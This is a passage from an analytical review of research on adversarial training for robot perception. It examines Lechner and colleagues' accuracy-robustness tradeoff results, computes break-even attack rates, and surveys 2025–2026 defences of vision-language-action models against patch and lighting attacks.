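| ViT-Large, budget 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

ViT-Large with AWP had 5.2 points lower test accuracy than ViT-Small, the most accurate network, but almost 89 points higher robust accuracy. It was also three points more accurate on the test set than ViT-Large with standard training. On these figures, someone who has to use ViT-Large would face no tradeoff, but someone free to choose any network would still lose some accuracy by choosing the robust one.

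AWP must have done more than prevent failed runs. Without it, the five ViT-Large runs at a budget of 8 averaged 47.2% on the test images, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so none of them can have scored above about 67%. Even the best of them was therefore more than 20 points below the average with AWP.

This is the strongest result in the study, and it changed how Lechner and colleagues described the effect of network size. In the first version, they stressed that larger convolutional networks were no better. In the published version, they instead reported a trend towards higher accuracy with size, especially with AWP, and noted that the most robust network in each family was the largest one trained with AWP. They also suggested that larger transformers with better training might close the gap entirely.

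However, the two columns in the table come from different sets of images. Lechner and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only on the old validation set, which resembles the training data, so the robust accuracy of ViT-Large with AWP on the new images is unknown. The model gets 11.1% of the new images wrong even without an attack, so its robust accuracy on them is at most 88.9% and probably lower.

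### How interval bound propagation certifies a network

The LiDAR experiment again used safety-domain training to rule out forward commands when an obstacle is too close. Interval bound propagation can guarantee this, which no finite number of test attacks can do.

The method starts with a lower and an upper limit for every reading. At safety level 1, the readings from three neighbouring beams lie between 0 and 0.2 metres, and each of the other 538 can be anywhere from 0 to 3 metres. Lechner and colleagues defined 240 such domains, one for each position of the obstacle in the middle part of the scan.

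Each unit in the network first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the smallest possible sum is

$$b + \sum_{w_i>0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i u_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant that the network has learned. Swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the largest possible sum. For example, take a unit that doubles the reading of a blocked beam (0 to 0.2) and subtracts the reading of a free one (0 to 3). Its result lies between −3 and 0.4. After ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.4.

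Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each of the seven command scores. For example, if the lowest possible score for "stay" is above the highest possible score for each of the three forward commands, the network cannot select a forward command for any scan in the domain. Training pushes the ranges apart until they meet this kind of condition.

The guarantee is sound, but the calculated ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two units both pass on the same reading, between 0 and 3, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval bound propagation treats the two inputs as independent and gives a range from −3 to 3. These overestimates grow from layer to layer, and making the ranges narrow enough may require sacrificing useful behaviour in the network.

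### LiDAR navigation

Lechner and colleagues tested four widths of the 2021 network. They trained the standard versions for 20 passes through the data and the certified versions for 2,000. The following accuracies are for ordinary validation scans and again average five runs:

| Safety level | 0.36 million parameters | 1.4 million | 3.2 million | 5.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
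| 1 | 75.1% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 53.9% |

Widening the network raised accuracy by 3.6 points at level 1, but it also raised the standard network's accuracy by 2.0 points, so the gap between them shrank only from 8.1 to 6.5 points. The widest network was only slightly less accurate at level 2, where it reached 78.5%.

Nearly all of the gain at level 1 came from the first increase in width. The two networks above the rough threshold from the law of robustness did no better than the one just below it. This gives no reason to expect much from even wider networks, though it does not refute the law, which concerns how smoothly a network can fit its training data.

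No certified network reached 80% accuracy, which Lechner and colleagues considered necessary for acceptable behaviour on the real robot. They based this threshold on the 2021 trials, in which a network with 76.8% accuracy passed five of seven scenarios and one with 84.7% passed all seven. The true threshold could lie anywhere between those two figures, so a network with 78.7% might pass all seven, but the researchers did not test the new networks on the robot.

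The smoother activation function, ELU, lowered accuracy by about ten points or more even under standard training, so it suited this task poorly. At level 1, the ELU networks fell to about 53%. Higher weight decay made little difference to small networks but made the wide ones unreliable. At level 1, the network with 3.2 million parameters averaged 65.9% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, which is almost exactly what three runs near 75% and two near 53% would produce.

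The repeated scores of 53% may come from networks that never drive forward. The seven commands are equally common in the data, and three of them are forward commands. A network that never drives forward gets all of those wrong, so it can score at most four sevenths, or 57.1%. It would score 53% if it classified most of the remaining scans correctly. The 2021 network at level 3 had reached 57.3% on its training scans, almost exactly the 57.1% maximum.

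None of the newer techniques raised accuracy at level 3 above 54%. The easiest way to satisfy a rule as broad as level 3, with ranges this loose, may be never to drive forward. That would explain why the 2021 robot failed all seven scenarios at level 3, including the one without obstacles, since a robot that never moves forward cannot follow a person who walks away. Lechner and colleagues do not report which commands the networks confused, so this explanation is an inference.

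## Do the results justify the authors' conclusion about practical robustness?

Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training still does robots more harm than good. Their results support this for robots that attackers rarely target, but they don't support the abstract's stronger claim that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Experiments on newer robot models in 2025 and 2026 found much smaller losses of accuracy, though mostly with other kinds of attack.

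### How the conclusion changed between versions

In the first version, Lechner and colleagues wrote that robots would need "more substantial advances" in robust learning before they could benefit. In the published abstract, after adding the better AWP results, they wrote more mildly that "progress is happening" but further advances are necessary.

Both abstracts use the phrase "order of magnitude", but for different comparisons. In the first, the harm from adversarial training is about ten times the improvement from the newer techniques. In the published one, the loss of clean accuracy is about ten times the robustness gained. These claims are separate, because a technique might recover only a tenth of the lost accuracy and the robustness could still justify the remaining loss.

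The conclusion also depends on how much one values accuracy relative to robustness. Lechner told TechTalks in 2021 that high standard accuracy should be the primary goal in most applications and robustness a secondary one. In the introduction to the paper's first version, Lechner and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position, asking why anyone should trust a robot that can be fooled by changes that would not affect a human's decision. Experiments can show how much of one goal a designer gives up for the other, but not which goal matters more.

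### Is the loss really ten times the gain?

The first version's claim holds only in the hardest settings. In autumn driving at a budget of 8, adversarial training raised the baseline network's crashes from 1 to 85. The transformer, the best of the alternatives, still crashed 78 times, so the harm (84 more crashes) was 12 times the improvement (7 fewer). In LiDAR navigation at level 3, the smallest network lost 31.4 points of accuracy, and extra width recovered 2.1 of them. But at level 1 it lost 8.1 points and extra width recovered 3.6, and in winter driving at a budget of 8 the transformer avoided 46 of the baseline's 51 crashes.

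Supporting the published claim requires a measure of the robustness gained, which the study provides only for the gesture task. It never tested the driving networks under attack. In the LiDAR task, the benefit is a mathematical guarantee about certain situations, which has no obvious equivalent in percentage points.

The gesture results contradict the published claim that adversarial training's accuracy loss is ten times its robustness gain. A ResNet50 trained at a budget of 4 scored 68.6% on the new test images, compared with 93.5% after standard training, a loss of 24.9 points. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8 from 2.3% to 77.0%, a gain of 74.7 points, or three times the loss. Even under the weakest attack, with a budget of 1, where the gain was only 10.1 points, the loss was about 2.5 times the gain.

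However, a robot benefits from robustness only when someone attacks it, whereas it pays for lost accuracy all the rest of the time. Suppose an attacker alters a share $p$ of the images the robot sees. If adversarial training loses $L$ points of clean accuracy and gains $G$ points under attack, the two networks have the same expected accuracy when

$$(1-p)\,L = p\,G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

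For the ResNet50, this is 24.9 / (24.9 + 74.7), or 25%. Below that attack rate, standard training gives more correct answers overall. The best transformers have a much lower break-even point, even against the most accurate standard network, ViT-Small:

| Adversarially trained network | Compared with (standard training) | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
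| ResNet50, budget 2 | ResNet50 | 17.5 points | 53.0 points | 25% |
| ResNet50, budget 4 | ResNet50 | 24.9 points | 74.7 points | 25% |
| ViT-Large, budget 2 | ViT-Small | 4.5 points | 66.3 points | 6% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8 with AWP | ViT-Small | 5.2 points | 88.9 points | 6% |

By the same reasoning, the phrase "order of magnitude" would be right if the expected loss were ten times the expected gain, or $(1-p)L = 10\,pG$. This happens when an attacker alters about 3% of images for the ResNet50 at a budget of 4, and about 0.6% for ViT-Large with AWP. Most robots probably face fewer attacks than that, so the claim may well be true of them. But it then depends on an assumption about attackers that Lechner and colleagues do not state in the abstract.

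These break-even rates are rough because they combine clean accuracy on the new test images with accuracy under attack on the old validation images. On the old images alone, the ResNet50 at a budget of 4 would lose only 2.7 points and break even at 3.5%. The new images are the better guide to how a robot would perform. On those alone, the model's accuracy under attack could not exceed 68.6%, so the break-even rate would be at least 27%, or about a third if accuracy under attack fell in the same proportion as clean accuracy.

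The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although an attacker can time an attack so that the error does the most damage. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the ResNet50's break-even rate falls from 25% to about 3%.

A robot may need a minimum accuracy to be usable at all. Lechner and colleagues inferred from the 2021 robot trials that the gesture network needs a validation accuracy above 90%. For the new images, they highlight scores above 80%. ViT-Large with AWP scores 88.9% on those images, just short of the higher threshold. The ResNet50 trained at a budget of 4 scores far below 80% on the same images, so it would be a poor choice even for a robot under frequent attack.

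### What the experiments left unmeasured

Under attack, a standard driving network that never crashes in summer might crash every time, or its steering might change too little to matter. Lechner and colleagues did not test which would happen. Small changes to an image do not necessarily send a car off the road, because the network receives a new image moments later and can correct the car's course.

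The robust accuracies for gestures come from I-FGSM alone. AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that Pang and colleagues used, is a stricter test. It adjusts its own step sizes, and one of its attacks does not use gradients, so it can expose networks that resist gradient attacks only because their gradients are uninformative. The I-FGSM results may therefore overstate how robust the adversarially trained networks were. The standard networks were already close to zero, so a stricter test would mainly shrink the gain from adversarial training, which would favour the authors' conclusion. The break-even rate would probably change little. If the ResNet50's robust accuracy were 67% instead of 77%, the rate would rise from 25% to 28%.

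A more serious weakness is that some results may come from a single training run. Lechner and colleagues report training 435 networks for the first version. The gesture task used 150 of these (30 settings with five runs each), and the LiDAR task used 240 (48 settings with five runs each). That leaves 45 networks for the 45 driving settings (five designs at nine budgets), or one run per setting. So the transformer's 5 winter crashes and the baseline's 51 each come from one trained network.

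The published version gives a total of 456, which is 21 more. AWP added nine driving settings and twelve gesture settings, so the new total also fits one run per setting. Yet the published tables give standard deviations for the AWP gesture networks, which would require several runs. Either the total leaves out the repeats or the deviations come from something else. It is therefore unclear how many runs produced the 88.9% for ViT-Large with AWP, which is the best evidence that the gap can close.

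### Newer robot models face different attacks

In the first version of the paper, Lechner and colleagues named large pretrained networks and attention-based networks as promising ways to make robots both robust and accurate. Many robotics researchers have since moved to large pretrained models that use attention, such as vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions.

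Size and pretraining alone have not made vision-language-action models robust. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports attacks on undefended models with the same attack budgets as the gesture experiments. At a budget of 4, success fell to nearly zero on some groups of simulated tasks, and at a budget of 8, the models failed almost completely on several.

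Most work on defending VLA models, however, concerns changes that people can see. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that an attacker often cannot alter a robot's image data directly. A printed patch in the camera's view is easier to arrange, and it can change the pixels in a small area by any amount. Coloured lighting can greatly change most of the image, but only in ways that light can. A network that resists tiny changes to every pixel may not resist patches or lighting, and vice versa. The newer results therefore do not repeat the 2023 test, but they also address how much performance a robot loses when it is made robust.

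### A much smaller loss against patches

Xu and colleagues defend a VLA model by retraining only its visual encoder, the part that turns images into internal representations. They train the encoder to represent an image with a patch as the original encoder represented the same image without it. They also train it to keep its representations of ordinary images unchanged, which directly protects clean performance.

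In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this defence on three VLA models. (Jinquan Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who developed TRADES.) They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects. The table shows the share of tasks completed in two of its groups, Goal and Long, which has longer tasks. Each figure generally comes from 500 attempts.

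| Model and task group | Clean, before → after defence | Under attack, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% → 92.2% | 49.6% → 89.4% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% → 78.6% | 32.8% → 72.6% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 27.6% |

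The defence lowered the clean success rate by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, a much smaller drop than adversarial training caused for the ResNet50 on gestures. The smallest drops amount to three or four attempts in 500 and could be due to chance.

These attacks were fairly easy to resist because the patches had been designed to fool the undefended model. A serious attacker would design new ones for the defended model. When Zhang and colleagues did this for OpenVLA-OFT, the defended model's success rate fell from 96.2% to 85.4% on Goal and from 85.2% to 43.8% on Long. The rate on Long was still more than four times the undefended model's 10.0%. At these lower success rates, the break-even attack rate is only about 1% on Goal and 2% on Long.

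The protection also depends on the type of patch. On OpenVLA, the same defence achieved only 2.8% success on Goal and 1.0% on Long against a patch attack that disrupts the model's attention. Another defence, SARF, achieved 73.0% and 43.2% against that attack and lowered clean success by less than half a percentage point. But SARF and the attention attack come from the same earlier paper, which shares authors with this one, and the comparison does not include patches redesigned to defeat SARF.

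Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid repeating the adversarial training for every new task. They took two models that already had the defence, each trained on different tasks, and calculated how the defence had changed the weights of each encoder. They averaged the two changes, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and rescaled the average so that its length matched the mean length of the originals:

$$\Delta = \frac{\|\Delta_1\| + \|\Delta_2\|}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar\Delta}{\|\bar\Delta\|}, \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}.$$

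Adding $\Delta$ to the encoder of an undefended OpenVLA-OFT model left clean success on Goal at 97.2% and achieved 81.2% success against redesigned patches. The transfer lowered clean success more in other cases, by 4.8 points for OpenVLA on Goal and by 5.2 points for π0 on Long.

On a real robot arm, printed patches cut π0's average success rate on four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the defence that Xu and colleagues designed raised it to 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the defended arm performed without a patch, so the physical trials do not show whether the defence lowers the success rate when there is no attack.

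### Why some methods lose less accuracy

The loss may be smaller partly because the encoder has to stay close to one that already works. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) gives some support to this idea in place recognition, where a system works out its location by matching a camera image to stored ones. Under plain adversarial training, two pretrained models lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy within three passes through the data, and no version of either gained robustness while losing 5 points or less. The anchored method reached 47.3% and 55.3% robust accuracy within that limit. Plain training eventually produced more robust models, but they lost about three times as much clean accuracy.

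In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain the tradeoff differently. A model should respond to fine detail in clean inputs but ignore much of it in disturbed ones, so training on both at once pulls the weights in different directions. They instead train first on increasingly disturbed images and instructions, then on clean data alone to restore ordinary performance. This improved OpenVLA's success by up to 12.6% under types of disturbance seen in training and by up to 7.8% under new ones. Most of these disturbances, such as sensor noise and garbled instructions, do not come from an attacker searching for the worst case.

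*Phantom Menace* (2026) also reports a defence against physical interference with cameras and microphones that uses adversarial training and preserves normal performance. But robustness in one type of input may not carry over to another. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025) found that existing VLA models with defences against visual disturbances were no more robust to disturbances in instructions, actions or the environment.

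### A loss that the benchmark did not detect

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that a small drop in performance on a benchmark can also be misleading. They attacked VLA models with a coloured spotlight and defended a small model, SmolVLA, by randomly changing the hue, brightness and other visual properties of its training images. This is data augmentation rather than, strictly, adversarial training, because the changes are random instead of the most damaging ones.

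In simulation, the spotlight reduced the undefended model's success rate to zero on three groups of tasks. The defence raised it to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%. Without an attack, the defended model was about as good as the original on the first two groups, but on the third its success rate fell from 58.4% to 50.2%.

The model had become robust largely by ignoring colour. When Watanabe and colleagues gave it black-and-white images, it still completed 90.5% of the tasks in the second group, while the undefended model completed 10.0%. Ignoring colour did not lower the model's benchmark score because the tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

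A real robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. With ordinary lighting, the undefended model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the defended one in 48.8%. In about 90% of its failures, the defended model picked up the wrong ball. This is a conditional error in the 2021 paper's terms, since the model worked well except where colour mattered.

Watanabe and colleagues then repeated the training without changing the hue. This version succeeded in 95.0% of trials under ordinary lighting and 88.8% under the spotlight, so it was both more accurate and more robust than the undefended model. The varied images may have helped it learn from only 240 demonstrations, much as mild adversarial training seems to have helped ViT-Large on gestures.

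The improvement was less clear on a second VLA model, π0.5. Under ordinary lighting, it succeeded in 47.5% of trials without a defence, 40.0% with the full colour changes and 51.3% when hue was left unchanged. These differences are too small to be reliable with 80 trials each. Even without a defence, π0.5 chose the wrong colour in most of its failures, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to its original pretraining.
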